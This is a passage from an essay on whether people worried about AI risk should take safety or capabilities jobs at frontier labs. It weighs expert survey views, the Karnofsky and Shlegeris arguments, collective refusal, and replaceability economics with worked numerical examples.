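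Other people in the discussion doubted that the ten could achieve much. One of them, apparently Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, wrote that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make someone else's work harder. Labs run complicated systems under many constraints, and even finding out how something works means bothering the people who built it. Another commenter added that most systems only just work, so any change has to bring enough benefit to justify the risk of breaking something. Shah later made an exception for checking afterwards what models had been doing inside the company, which he thought would inconvenience people only a little. A defender of the post suggested that he was generalising from Google, whose systems are more complicated than most. But if Shah is broadly right, the ten would need the political capital they lack in Shlegeris's scenario.

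They also disagreed about computing power. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the group having 3% of the company's total. A defender of that figure, apparently Ryan Greenblatt, who had developed many of the ideas with Shlegeris, calculated that ten people out of about 1,000 researchers would get 1% based on headcount. He raised the estimate because some of the group's projects, such as monitoring how staff use the models, would seem reasonable to colleagues who did not share its fears. Shah started from the same 1% but lowered it to perhaps 0.3%. He argued that safety staff need less computing power than a team that trains large models, and that the company presumably finds their work less useful than other research, since otherwise its other researchers would already be doing it. Another commenter thought that 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its own safety team, and OpenAI did not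 keep that promise.

At a company that spent $10 billion a year on computing, the three estimates would come to $300 million, $100 million and $30 million. Shah did not think it mattered much which was right, because a team can do useful safety work with 0.3% of the computing budget. The disagreement matters more for what it suggests about how much goodwill the ten could expect. The higher estimate suggests that colleagues see the point of some of their work, and the lower one that the company merely tolerates them.

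Shah also doubted that the ten would be the right people. He thought that a very well-chosen group might achieve something but that ten safety researchers picked at random probably would not, and he saw no reason to expect a well-chosen group at a careless company. A defender of the post agreed that some of the ten would need drive and political skill that are unusual among people in AI safety. An applicant therefore has to ask whether she has these qualities, as well as whether the lab has a gap. The company could shut out even a skilful group. One commenter suggested that it might stop its teams from knowing about each other's work, learn to avoid hiring people who worry about misalignment, or give its most important project to a small trusted circle.

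Shlegeris's scenario also assumes that safety measures have a good chance of adoption if they place little burden on the lab. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026) questions a related assumption, that developers choose safety measures by weighing the safety gained against the burden. If they don't, a safety employee at a careless lab might find that an effective proposal fails for reasons that have little to do with how much it would burden the lab.

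Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in early 2025, discussed Shlegeris's argument that July in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He thought the argument was legitimate but proposed that, of every ten talented people who care a lot about safety, eight or nine should go to the most responsible company they can find and one or two should go elsewhere. People often do better work among colleagues who share their aims. If most of the best safety people went to the worst companies, responsible companies would also lose their advantage in recruiting, and rivals would be under less pressure to improve. He added that people who had chosen the company that needed them more seemed to feel worse about how it had gone.

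Karnofsky's proportions are a rule of thumb, and they favour companies like his own employer, whose president is his wife. They are still compatible with what Shlegeris wants. If a thousand safety-motivated people took lab jobs, a tenth would be enough to put ten people in each of ten careless companies. The two men differ mainly in emphasis, and Karnofsky would not send anyone alone. He predicts that anyone who joins a company with no safety staff will have a terrible time.

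In February 2026, Dylan Scandinaro left a safety team at Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness. *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire* (Tang, 2026) reported that the job was advertised with base pay of up to $555,000 a year. Scandinaro wrote of risks of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and said there was a lot of work to do and little time to do it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* (2026). Those remarks explain why he thought the work was urgent, but not why he thought it would do more good at OpenAI. His post also fits Shlegeris's scenario poorly, because the ten people in that scenario have hardly any standing, whereas OpenAI's chief executive personally announced Scandinaro's appointment.

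### Capabilities roles as a source of skills and influence

Some advocates also defend capabilities roles. In 80,000 Hours' 2022 survey of experts, Expert 1 gave the clearest version of the career capital argument. On this view, a junior engineer will probably do more good later with the skills she gains than harm now through her work, even if advancing capabilities is quite harmful.

Expert 1 thought the advice would probably change for someone highly confident that advancing capabilities is extremely bad, especially if bringing capabilities forward by a month did much more harm than bringing alignment research forward by a month did good. The argument therefore depends on how large that harm is relative to the benefit, which Expert 1 did not estimate.

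Expert 1 also told applicants to ask about the lab's safety team first, since many people can move their work at least partly towards safety. Expert 1 then advised them to avoid settling into a comfortable job where they keep getting promoted but never quite start on the most important safety work. Expert 1 was most enthusiastic about alignment researchers who spend part of their careers at labs and part outside them, because they learn different things in each setting.

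Other respondents cared more about influence. Expert 8 thought that safety researchers do much of their good by influencing the norms of their field and their employer, rather than through their research. Teams that do not work on safety will eventually have to put safety ideas into practice, so it helps if some of their members understand those ideas. Expert 8 also expected some work that now looks like capabilities research to become central to safety. Several years earlier, many people in the field saw interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, as peripheral.

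Expert 8's case rests on the beliefs that one more researcher hardly speeds AI up and that faster progress now harms safety much less than being well placed when AI becomes dangerous helps it. Expert 8 did not extend this reasoning to large labs or funders, whose decisions affect the pace much more.

To use such influence, Expert 10 said, an employee should spend at least 95% of her working time doing her job well and the rest questioning the company's decisions, because criticism from a high performer is much more powerful. An employee who is not performing well should, in the expert's view, concentrate on improving or leave. This advice is awkward for someone in a capabilities role, who must become very good at making models more powerful before she can be an influential critic.

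Expert 4 thinks a capabilities role is worth taking for influence only if it is very senior and the person intends to lobby for work on catastrophic risk, but would accept a more junior role for someone who wants skills. Someone who joins to learn should leave for safety work after a few years, before her contribution to capabilities grows large, while someone who joins for influence has to stay and be promoted. Someone who joins to learn but ends up staying for influence, without noticing the change, no longer has her original justification for the job. Expert 4 also observed that if AGI arrives sooner, worried employees will have less time to reach influential positions. An engineer who speeds up AI while working toward a senior position therefore leaves herself less time to use it.

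### Helping the more careful company win

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that some ways of reducing AI risk are open only to a company that can compete at the frontier. Such a company can make safety measures practical enough for rivals to copy. It can attract good staff by being responsible, which pushes rivals to become more responsible too. It can also study how powerful models behave in real use and publish what it finds. A careful company that falls far behind can do much less of this. On his argument, an engineer who helps the company keep up therefore contributes indirectly to its safety work, even if she never works on safety and gains nothing from the job that she can use later.

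Critics object that this is how races start, with every lab saying it must keep up with the others even though all of them would be safer if they slowed down together. Karnofsky accepts the principle behind the objection. If the world would be better off if everyone who thinks like you behaved differently, as with littering, you should behave differently. He denies that AI development is such a case, because many of the other companies do not believe in the risks or do not mind them, and would be delighted to see Anthropic withdraw.

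Karnofsky expects that if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, the result would be "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down". He would like AI to progress more slowly, but he thinks this way of slowing it would make things worse on balance, because it would leave AI development to people who don't share his concerns. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggests that a withdrawal might have worked better around 2019, when there were fewer labs and their leaders were more worried. Karnofsky agrees that the effect would have been larger then, though still moderate, and doubts that people would have done much with the extra time.

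Karnofsky's evidence that good practice spreads from careful companies to others is mixed. RLHF and related training methods have spread through the industry, but he acknowledges that some people see them as commercial innovations. Companies that copy a technique because it improves their products may not copy one that only makes them safer. He also mentions Anthropic's classifiers, which make it harder for users to trick a model into giving forbidden help, but says a company has to put in more work before others can easily adopt them. The third route, informing the world, doesn't depend on rivals copying anything and is probably the easiest to defend.

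A few years earlier, Karnofsky was not sure that a company could compete at the frontier and still put safety first. He now thinks Anthropic does both, but warns that this may not last. He acknowledges that he is hardly a neutral judge, and wants people to examine his arguments rather than trust him. He does not think everyone who wants to work on AI safety should join Anthropic. He also gave up less by joining than most people would, because working at a non-profit can let people be seen as neutral, and nobody would have seen him that way.

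Expert 9 in the survey said that people who speed up progress so that the "most safety-minded actors" get to AGI first are "extremely irresponsible". Advocates of this approach also often excuse capabilities work by saying that one engineer makes little difference to the pace of AI. If that is true, she probably also makes little difference to whether the careful company stays ahead, so helping it stay ahead is only a weak reason for her to take the job. The exception is an engineer good enough to change the company's position, but she may also speed up the whole field.

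### Better faith between the labs

Expert 11 defended capabilities work for a different reason. This expert thought that, among the things people can influence, existential risk from AI depends mainly on whether the first two to five major labs to develop transformative AI can deal with each other and the public in good faith. The labs would need enough trust to agree on and enforce norms that prevent many smaller labs from forming and doing something rash. Someone who builds that trust might therefore do good at a major lab even if her daily work advances capabilities.

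Expert 11 quantified how much trust she would have to build to justify working on capabilities. One lab may fear that another will turn against it if the other develops transformative AI first. An employee who lowers the first lab's estimate of the probability of this by 1%, without deceiving anyone, has made a "1% good-faith-contribution", which Expert 11 considers significant. A contribution of 0.1% might be too small, and 10% would be more than enough.

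The 1% could mean a percentage point or a hundredth of the existing estimate. If the first lab put the probability of betrayal at 40%, the employee would have to bring it down to 39% on the first reading and 39.6% on the second. The difference hardly matters in practice, because nobody measures these beliefs and an employee could not tell a contribution of 1% from one of 0.1%. The thresholds mainly show how much influence an employee would need for the argument to work. A negotiator or a respected senior scientist with friends at several labs might plausibly change what one company expects of another, but an engineer who works on training efficiency probably would not.

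Expert 11 warned off people who cannot tell whether they are building trust, and added the condition that an employee who has a brilliant idea that would bring AGI forward by six months should probably not tell her employer. Expert 11 thought the job might still be worth taking because she could keep the idea to herself, but she would have to withhold her best work from the people paying her for it.

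Expert 11 and Karnofsky can both recommend jobs at a frontier lab, but they expect different things of the companies. Expert 11's plan works only if the leading labs can learn to trust one another enough to enforce common rules. Karnofsky thinks so many of them want to race that one company's restraint wouldn't help much. An applicant who agrees with Karnofsky has less reason to expect better relations between labs to hold when the stakes are highest, and so less reason to take a capabilities job to improve those relations.

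## The case for refusing the job

People who advise against lab jobs disagree about which jobs to refuse. One writer on the EA Forum told several software engineers who asked about working at a frontier lab not to do it. The writer advises against any role, including safety roles, at an organisation that openly sets out to build AGI, and recommends that existing staff leave. Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, objects specifically to technical safety research at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Ellen would still welcome employees who limited what the models are for and who may use them, which is how engineers in other industries begin to make a machine safe.

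Other critics reject only some roles or some companies. In 80,000 Hours' 2022 survey, Expert 9 thought that some companies that talk a lot about safety have large teams accelerating capabilities, sometimes privately, and that joining those teams is probably harmful. Raemon wanted 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI's jobs from its job board but was less sure about Anthropic's. A post debated in the EA Forum discussion *What could be more topical on the EAF* accuses Anthropic's leaders of quietly dropping safety commitments and lobbying against strong regulation. It concludes that applicants should treat the company as an ordinary lab in the AI race.

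These positions rest on four separate arguments, which concern the consequences of the work, the legitimacy it gives the lab, whether taking part is wrong in itself, and what worried people could achieve by refusing together.

### Consequences

The EA Forum writer argues that a lab's main product is research that makes AI more powerful, and that no lab is on track to align AI smarter than people, so helping a lab brings the catastrophe closer. Expert 5, who made a similar argument in 2022, compared AI companies to firms pulling an asteroid towards Earth in the hope of profit. Some people inside the labs now accept that there is no plan. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company "is trying its best" but does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and is not clearly on track to solve the problem (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn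 AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

Expert 3 gave an example of why time matters. Suppose somebody would destroy the world with AGI five years after its invention, and some alignment problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one. Those five years would be enough for only half the work. If progress before and after AGI simply adds up, researchers must do the other half beforehand, which takes ten years. They would finish in time if AGI were twelve years away, but not if capabilities researchers brought it forward by three years. Hiring more alignment researchers would not make up for the lost time, because Expert 3 has in mind problems that people must solve one step at a time.

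Expert 3's numbers are illustrative, and the conclusion depends on them. If having an AGI to study cut the 20 years to four, the five years afterwards would be enough, and earlier AGI would do no harm in this way. People who see alignment as an engineering problem, best studied on advanced models, believe something like this. Expert 9 condemns people who speed up AI for this reason but does not explain why they are wrong about how much advanced models would help.

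Expert 3 also thought that having many careful teams could do harm. If several teams each believe they can tell when a system is safe, the outcome depends on the most mistaken one. If five teams each had a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, and their errors were independent, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them would approve it. This counts against joining yet another competitor, even if its staff are as careful as they claim.

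Expert 9 argued that a very talented person doubles her impact by choosing safety over capabilities, because she both delays capabilities progress and speeds up alignment. This applies only to someone who would otherwise have worked on capabilities, and her impact exactly doubles only if the two effects are equally large. The argument is not a reason to refuse a safety role at a lab.

The EA Forum writer argues against those roles on the grounds that most lab safety research enables or excuses further scaling without addressing the hard problems. The writer is less concerned that managers will force safety researchers to work on capabilities. RLHF, for example, made chatbots marketable. Research on scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise AI, relies on building systems as good as human researchers while alignment is still unsolved. Developers could even use tests of dangerous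 capabilities, including those our engineer has an offer to build, as targets for improving a model.

The writer credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark safety research, but thinks labs put far more effort into making AI powerful than into making it safe, and that one more researcher would not substantially improve the odds. If she did find something important, a binding agreement might stop her from taking it elsewhere.

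The writer also doubts that a safety-motivated employee could do much good by warning the public or changing the company from within. Labs will probably keep their most sensitive information from junior staff. An employee can usually blow the whistle only once, and she may never see a single unmistakable sign that she should. To change the company's course, she would have to win influence in an organisation committed to speed, keep her own judgement, oppose the company's financial interests and withstand the reaction. The writer does not think such a person needs the job to learn, either, since anyone a lab would hire for machine learning research can probably already do good research elsewhere.

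These are plausible obstacles. As evidence that people usually fail to overcome them, the writer cites the many safety-focused people who left OpenAI, but their departures don't show how much they achieved before leaving or what other employees achieved by staying.

The case against safety roles also has an internal tension, because the writer thinks one more safety researcher would barely improve the odds, yet calls joining a lab's capabilities effort one of the gravest mistakes a person can make. In a population of eight billion, a one-in-a-million increase in the probability of human extinction means about 8,000 more deaths in expectation, and an equal decrease saves just as many people. To rule out safety roles, the writer would have to show that they usually do more to speed AI up than to make it safer, but the examples show only that they can speed it up.

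### Legitimacy

Ellen gives several reasons against doing safety research at a lab. He doubts that anyone can invent general ways to contain AI systems as fast as other engineers make those systems more complex, and he expects competition to pull safety staff into work they did not agree to do. His evidence for the second point includes a rumour he could not confirm that Google was making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their time on its Gemini model.

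He also accuses labs of "safety-washing", or using safety research to look responsible. A serious-looking safety team helps a lab recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell products. On this argument, a researcher could do harm even if all her results made AI safer. For example, lawmakers considering whether to require independent tests for new models may leave the matter to the company if it can point to respected scientists who already test its models.

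One ordinary hire probably does little to make a lab look careful, since a lab with 120 safety staff looks no more careful than one with 119. The argument applies more strongly to famous researchers and to a lab's first safety hires. Buck Shlegeris also expects these first hires to do unusual good at a careless company, so they would have the largest effect both on the lab's safety and on how careful it looks.

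A reader replied to Ellen that if a good candidate refuses, the lab will hire someone less skilled and less concerned about safety. The safety-washing would continue slightly less effectively, and the company would have one fewer person arguing for caution. The reader thought this mattered because people in an organisation tend to converge on shared beliefs. An engineer outside the safety department might be taken more seriously than a safety researcher, because colleagues expect safety researchers to worry.

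Ellen said he would rather see less talented, "sketchy-looking people" join the labs. Presumably this would make it easier for the public to see what the labs are like. But outsiders would have to notice the decline in quality, and they can rarely judge a lab's safety staff because much of the work is confidential.

Another reader argued that even a largely ceremonial safety job could be worth having. Capabilities researchers might take the risks more seriously if they ate lunch every day with somebody who was worried. The safety employee could also leave a written record of internal objections, and would already be in place if the company's politics changed. Ellen said his view depended mainly on whistleblowing. If employees did expose malpractice, he would have some hope that their presence did more good than harm. He wanted them to start with existing harms, such as the use of copyrighted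 works in training data, rather than wait for a clear sign of danger to humanity. The reader who had warned about less concerned hires saw nothing to expose yet, since everybody already knew the labs were trying to build AGI.

Candid employees can take legitimacy away from a lab as well as lend it. When a safety lead like Hubinger says publicly that his employer has no plan, he gives lawmakers a reason to intervene. The Irish Times reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) that after he and others spoke out, Representative Ro Khanna called it "a wake-up call" for Congress and proposed a regulatory agency for AI. However, some people may trust a company more because it lets its staff speak so freely.

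### Taking part in imposing the risk

Expert 5 thought spreading advances in capabilities was unacceptable because of its consequences, but also "deontologically" and "as a human being". A deontological view holds that some acts are wrong even when they don't make the outcome worse. Applied to lab jobs, the argument is that a lab exposes billions of people to a risk of death they have not agreed to, and nobody should help it do so.

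This argument does not depend on who would fill the post. Suppose a prison will execute a prisoner whichever doctor gives the injection. A doctor who believes the killing is wrong would not usually think it acceptable to give the injection just because a colleague would, since the colleague's willingness affects only who does the killing. Similarly, an engineer might refuse to train a dangerous model even if her replacement would do identical work and refusing would not change the probability of catastrophe.

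Joe Carlsmith agrees that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive, but he thinks it is permissible for some safety researchers to work at one. The prison example gives his view some support. A doctor who treats inmates also works for the prison, but she takes no part in the executions, and few people would want her to resign.

Safety roles are harder to classify than the prison doctor's. The engineer is restraining the lab if her tests sometimes lead it to withhold a model, but her tests are closer to a step in the release if the lab would release every model anyway and cites them to reassure the public. The complicity argument therefore applies most clearly to people who train or sell models.

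The case for refusing also needs a limit, because many people outside the labs contribute to the risk. Someone who pays for a chatbot helps to fund the next model, and so does a saver whose pension fund owns shares in an AI company. Most people would judge an engineer at a lab more harshly because her contribution is larger and more direct, but opponents of lab jobs have not said how large or direct a contribution must be before it is wrong. The size of the danger also matters. Few people would think it wrong to work at a lab if the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years were one in a billion, but Hubinger puts it above 10%.

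A strict refusal can also have bad consequences. If one employee could lower the probability of extinction from 20% to 19.99%, her work would save 800,000 lives in expectation. Someone who believes that any participation is wrong has to either accept the loss of those lives or allow an exception for people who make the lab less dangerous.

### Refusing together

Ellen thinks it is limiting to treat the choice as an individual one, since refusing a job, like protesting, works better when more people do it. He believes that if 80,000 Hours and other EA organisations stopped recommending lab jobs and said openly that the labs had not kept their side of the bargain, a whole community would see that it may need to restrict the labs' work. Expert 3 also expected a benefit if all conscientious people refused to do capabilities work until there was a better account of how to align AI, and thought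 that each person who took such a job undermined that benefit.

A collective refusal might slow the labs by depriving them of talent. Nobody in this debate has worked out how many people would need to refuse, but the available figures suggest it would be a lot. In July 2026, employees of several frontier labs signed a letter asking for ways to slow the automated development of AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, counts more than 1,300 signatures, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports more than 1,100. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, so probably only some of the signatories would leave.

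Even if 1,300 people left, the labs could replace that number quickly. Anthropic alone added about 4,400 employees between the end of 2024 and 30 September 2026, or roughly 200 a month. At that rate, it would hire 1,300 people in a little over six months.

Who refuses may matter more than how many do, though. Expert 9 thinks that the best researchers and engineers each account for a large share of progress, and if so, a hundred of them could slow a lab more than a thousand ordinary employees. Nolan reports that senior researchers signed the letter, and that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, says senior employees tend to be the most worried about extinction. If many senior employees refused, they might have a real effect.

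But much would depend on which labs they left. Suppose the most careful lab would build a dangerous model in 24 months and a less careful rival would do so in 25. If resignations delayed the careful lab by six months, the first dangerous model would arrive one month later, and the rival would build it. The overall delay would be longer if the rival depended on copying the leader. The EA Forum writer doubts that insiders can slow AI down because the most reckless driver sets the pace. The same point counts against a refusal confined to the careful labs. If the people who refuse come mostly from safety teams, the labs would also lose much of their safety research but little of their ability to build powerful models.

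Holden Karnofsky predicts that AI development would slow only slightly if everyone who shares his fears stayed away. Carlsmith also doubts that their example would sway companies determined to race.

A refusal could also work by damaging the labs' standing, which might take far fewer people. A public refusal by many respected researchers could persuade voters and lawmakers even if the labs filled every vacancy. The reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 offers some support for this. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that his post drew more than 115 million views within days. But two employees who had stayed, Hubinger and Marks, publicly confirmed some of what he wrote, which probably made his warning harder to dismiss. They could not have done this as insiders if they had always refused to work at labs.

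Likewise, only current employees can withdraw their labour together, as in a strike, or threaten to leave. The collective argument may therefore give some of them a reason to stay until enough colleagues are ready to act, while still giving outsiders a reason not to join.

### Calls to quit and the people who stayed

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Coxon urged other researchers to think twice about their work and suggested that they take "this moment to call for different conditions", so he was not simply telling them to resign. The journalist Taylor Lorenz complained that he gave no specific examples of negligence that anyone could correct, Fortune (2026) reported. This is a fair criticism of his post as a guide to what companies should change, but an argument against building superintelligence at all does not need an example of misconduct.

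The writer who attacked Anthropic's leadership on the EA Forum had similarly urged employees to consider stopping work on general capabilities or to press the company for stronger governance.

Hubinger and Marks agreed with much of what Coxon said about the danger but kept their jobs. According to Nolan, Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* calls this a trap where nobody believes they can stop unilaterally. The trap may explain why a company continues, but it doesn't justify an employee staying. She can stop her own work whenever she likes, so to defend staying she has to say what good she does there.

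Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, suggested one answer when she announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She told people who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". After Coxon resigned, staff at several companies had already urged their executives to pause development, and Sam Altman told OpenAI employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to The Irish Times. The staff may have influenced him, but it is hard to know how much, because OpenAI's leaders had also been warning about the pace of AI.

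Another writer thought OpenAI employees had a duty to stop doing good work, but not to quit, and proposed that they ignore bugs and unplugged cables. The suggestion may not have been entirely serious. An employee who followed it would lose the credibility that comes from doing her job well, and careless work on a powerful model could be dangerous.

On LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, one reader answered a plea to quit by arguing that worried employees should stay and wait. This reader put the chance that AI will kill everyone above 50%, but expected any replacement to be almost as good at capabilities research and to care much less about the danger. Employees who stayed could join in when many of their colleagues tried to persuade the company to pause. Anyone who stays for this reason has to decide in advance what would make her act, or she may keep improving the models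 while she waits for a clearer sign.

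## Who would fill the job otherwise

The reader who urged worried employees to stay and the reader who defended lab safety jobs against Ellen both assumed that a replacement would do the work almost as well but care less about catastrophe. Effective altruists first developed this replaceability argument for other careers, such as medicine, charity work and banking, and some later regretted how they had used it.

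### From charity work to harmful jobs

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) imagines a graduate called Sophie who can either work for a charity in a poor country or take a lucrative job and give away two-thirds of her pay. At the charity, she would save ten lives a week. But many people want charity jobs, so if she didn't take hers, the charity would hire its second choice, who might save nine. Sophie would then make a difference of one life a week. Her donations would make a larger difference relative to their size, because whoever took the lucrative job in her place would probably give away very little.

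MacAskill applies the same subtraction to jobs that do harm. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company so that she can donate her salary. Somebody else would otherwise have had the job, and she is unlikely to cause more carbon dioxide emissions than that person would have. MacAskill reasons that nobody is worse off and the people she gives money to are better off. He also cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, spent the proceeds on saving 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have.

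A capabilities role at a frontier lab differs a lot from both cases. The researcher's own output may do the harm, and the lab makes her an offer because it expects more of that output from her than from the next candidate. She could work badly on purpose, as Schindler did, but someone who wants skills or influence from the job has to do it well. At most, then, the argument shows that she does less harm than her output suggests.

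*The replaceability effect*, an early post from 80,000 Hours, uses investment banking as its example. It argues that so many people want the top jobs, and differ so little in ability, that a banker does much less harm than she might first think. The post mentions that a displaced candidate will push somebody else out of another job, and so on down a chain, but treats these effects as small in such a competitive field. Benjamin Todd's *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012) gives them more weight. It calls the plain comparison between a worker and her replacement the "Simple Analysis" and criticises it for ignoring the rest of the chain.

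In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours apologised for having sometimes told people that their direct impact in a job was typically near zero, and for using this as a partial defence of harmful careers. Some readers had concluded that the harm they did at work didn't matter, and others that there was no point in joining an excellent non-profit. The charity feared that it had put people off working for 80,000 Hours itself. It now said that nobody knows how much of a worker's effect would happen anyway. If half of it would, the other half of a large harm or benefit is still large.

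Someone who excuses her capabilities research because a colleague would have done it also has to discount the impact of safety research for the same reason. The discounts may differ in size, but she needs a reason to think so, for example that labs can choose among many able engineers but know few people who can test a model for dangerous capabilities.

### A worked example

Suppose an engineer and one other candidate are competing for a lab job, and the lab prefers her. Whichever of them does not take it works somewhere else. Her counterfactual impact is then:

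(her work − his work in the same post) + (what he does instead) − (what she would have done elsewhere)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a safety-motivated candidate would produce 1.2 units of progress in a capabilities role and the next candidate in line would produce 1.0, ignoring what either would do elsewhere. If the lab has a fixed number of posts, hiring the first candidate adds 0.2 units. If it instead hires everyone above a certain bar, it would hire the second candidate either way, so the first adds the full 1.2. With a fixed number of posts, if the lab would need six months to fill a three-year post with the second candidate, that candidate would produce only about 0.83 units, and the first would add 0.37.

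Even when a lab has a fixed number of posts, a hire can have a large effect on the whole field. Suppose the runner-up joins a rival that has room for him and produces 1.0 units there. The first lab gains 0.2 and the rival gains 1.0, so the field advances by 1.2, as much as if the first lab had hired both candidates. Someone who fears acceleration should care about this total. She is replaceable only if most of the people her lab turns away don't do similar work at other labs. But if she would otherwise have produced 1.2 units at a rival, the last term of the formula cancels her contribution, and her choice of lab affects only which lab benefits.

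Now take a safety role. The runner-up is just as able but cares less about catastrophe, and he would spend half his time on lesser problems such as rude answers. She would remove 1.2 units of risk and he would remove 0.6. If she declined, she would remove 1.0 unit at a non-profit. The total depends on where he goes:

| If she takes the post, the runner-up… | Her work minus his | What he does instead | Her work elsewhere | Total |
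|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaves AI | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| does safety work at a rival lab | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| does capabilities work at a rival lab | 0.6 | −0.3 | 1.0 | −0.7 |
| works at the non-profit in her place | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| joins the same lab anyway | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | +0.2 |

She does the same tests in every row, but the total is positive in some rows and negative in others because it also depends on what the man she displaces does next. The result is best when he goes to the non-profit, because its managers would have him spend more of his time on catastrophic risks. It is worst when he takes a capabilities job, which adds 0.3 units of risk.

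The example also shows that two safety candidates can be equally able without being interchangeable. The less he cares about catastrophe, the more the lab's safety work gains from hiring her instead. But if he cares less, he may also be more willing to take a capabilities job when he loses this one. *Replaceability with differing priorities* makes the general point that someone who takes a post that a similar candidate would have filled may mostly be advancing that candidate's priorities, which may differ a good deal from her own.

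### How many jobs one more worker creates

Most employers fall somewhere between having a fixed number of posts and hiring everyone above a bar. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* uses the textbook model of supply and demand to estimate where different occupations fall in that range. When one more person is willing to do a kind of work, pay for it drops very slightly. Employers then create a few more jobs, and a few other workers leave for better pay elsewhere, so the newcomer fills either a new job or one that someone else has left.

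How much comes from each depends on how strongly employers and workers respond to pay. Let *e*<sub>d</sub> be the percentage by which employers would expand their staff if pay fell by 1%, and *e*<sub>s</sub> the percentage of workers who would leave. The newcomer then adds *e*<sub>d</sub> / (*e*<sub>s</sub> + *e*<sub>d</sub>) jobs. If the two responses are equally strong, she adds half a job and displaces half a worker, on average. In the capabilities example, she then contributes 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 units.

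80,000 Hours guessed how many workers a field or employer gains when one more person joins. It put the figure near zero for people entering medical school, because the number of places is fixed. It guessed less than half for banking and consultancy, whose staff can easily move to other industries, and between a half and one for charities, whose staff are reluctant to leave. For a very specialised employer that cannot find enough suitable people, such as the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time, it guessed close to one.

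These are informed guesses, because economists have trouble measuring how much workers and employers in a particular occupation respond to pay. Estimates of how much a 1% pay rise increases the supply of nurses to a single hospital range from 0.1% to 3.8%. If the same rise reduced the number of nurses the hospital wanted to employ by 1%, one more willing nurse would add about 0.9 jobs on the lowest estimate and 0.2 on the highest.

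Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, thought many people had underestimated the effect of taking a job. He pointed to Jane Street, a trading firm that he said hired as many qualified people as it could find, so nobody lost a place when somebody else joined. A commenter called Paul replied that such firms still have to decide where to set the bar. As more good people enter a field, each further hire is worth less, so over several years firms may raise their standards and turn away people they would once have taken, even if their hiring looks unlimited in any one month. In the same discussion, Todd suggested that one more worker typically adds between 0.2 and 0.8 jobs. If a worker produces 1.2 units and their replacement would have produced 1.0, the worker's impact would then be between 0.4 and 1.0 units, so neither 0.2 (full replacement) nor 1.2 (no replacement) is a good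 default.

The model suits junior jobs better than senior ones. It assumes that many employers compete for many workers of about equal skill. Having only a few employers changes the result little, but the model fails when a few specialists have skills that nobody else has.

*How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger and Heining, 2022) uses 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers in Germany to study what happens when firms lose people without warning. The remaining workers' wages rose on average and they became more likely to stay, which suggests that their employers now needed them more. If firms could hire equally good replacements at the going wage, the deaths should not have affected the remaining workers' wages. When a highly skilled or specialised worker died, wages fell for colleagues in other occupations, presumably because some of their work had depended on that worker. Jäger and Heining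 conclude that replacing a worker is costly, especially where skills are specialised and few people have them.

That finding applies more to resigning from a lab than to declining an offer. When a researcher who has worked on a model for two years leaves, the lab loses her knowledge of it. She may therefore be much harder to replace than when she was hired, in which case quitting would do more harm or good than declining the offer would have.

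### How good the next candidate is

In its guide to lab jobs, 80,000 Hours is unconvinced by the argument that doing harmful work there makes no difference because so many people apply. A job offer suggests that the applicant would do the work better than the next person, which makes things worse if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent. 80,000 Hours also thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor.

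How much better she would do the work depends on how unequal the applicants are. *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (80,000 Hours, 2019) simulated applicants drawn at random from two distributions of ability. When ability followed a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between the best two applicants shrank as more people applied and settled at about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people differ). When it followed a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are far better than everybody else, as with citations of academic papers, the gap grew with the number of applicants, because a larger pool was more likely to include someone exceptional. If ability is distributed in this second way, the best of a thousand applicants could be harder to replace than the best of ten.

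The charity did not know which distribution fits real jobs. Even in the log-normal case, the gap stopped growing if ability was somewhat less unequal. It also shrank when the charity allowed for employers sometimes misjudging which candidate is best.

The model's result is different for an employer that hires many people at once. In the log-normal version, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. If a lab has ten posts and one of its top ten applicants declines, it hires the eleventh, so it loses almost nothing if the tenth declines but a good deal if the first does. An ordinary offer from a company growing as fast as Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that the candidate is much better than whoever would replace her, unless she knows that she ranked near the top. Fast hiring may show that a lab is short of people, as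 80,000 Hours says, but it also undermines the charity's point about what an offer proves.

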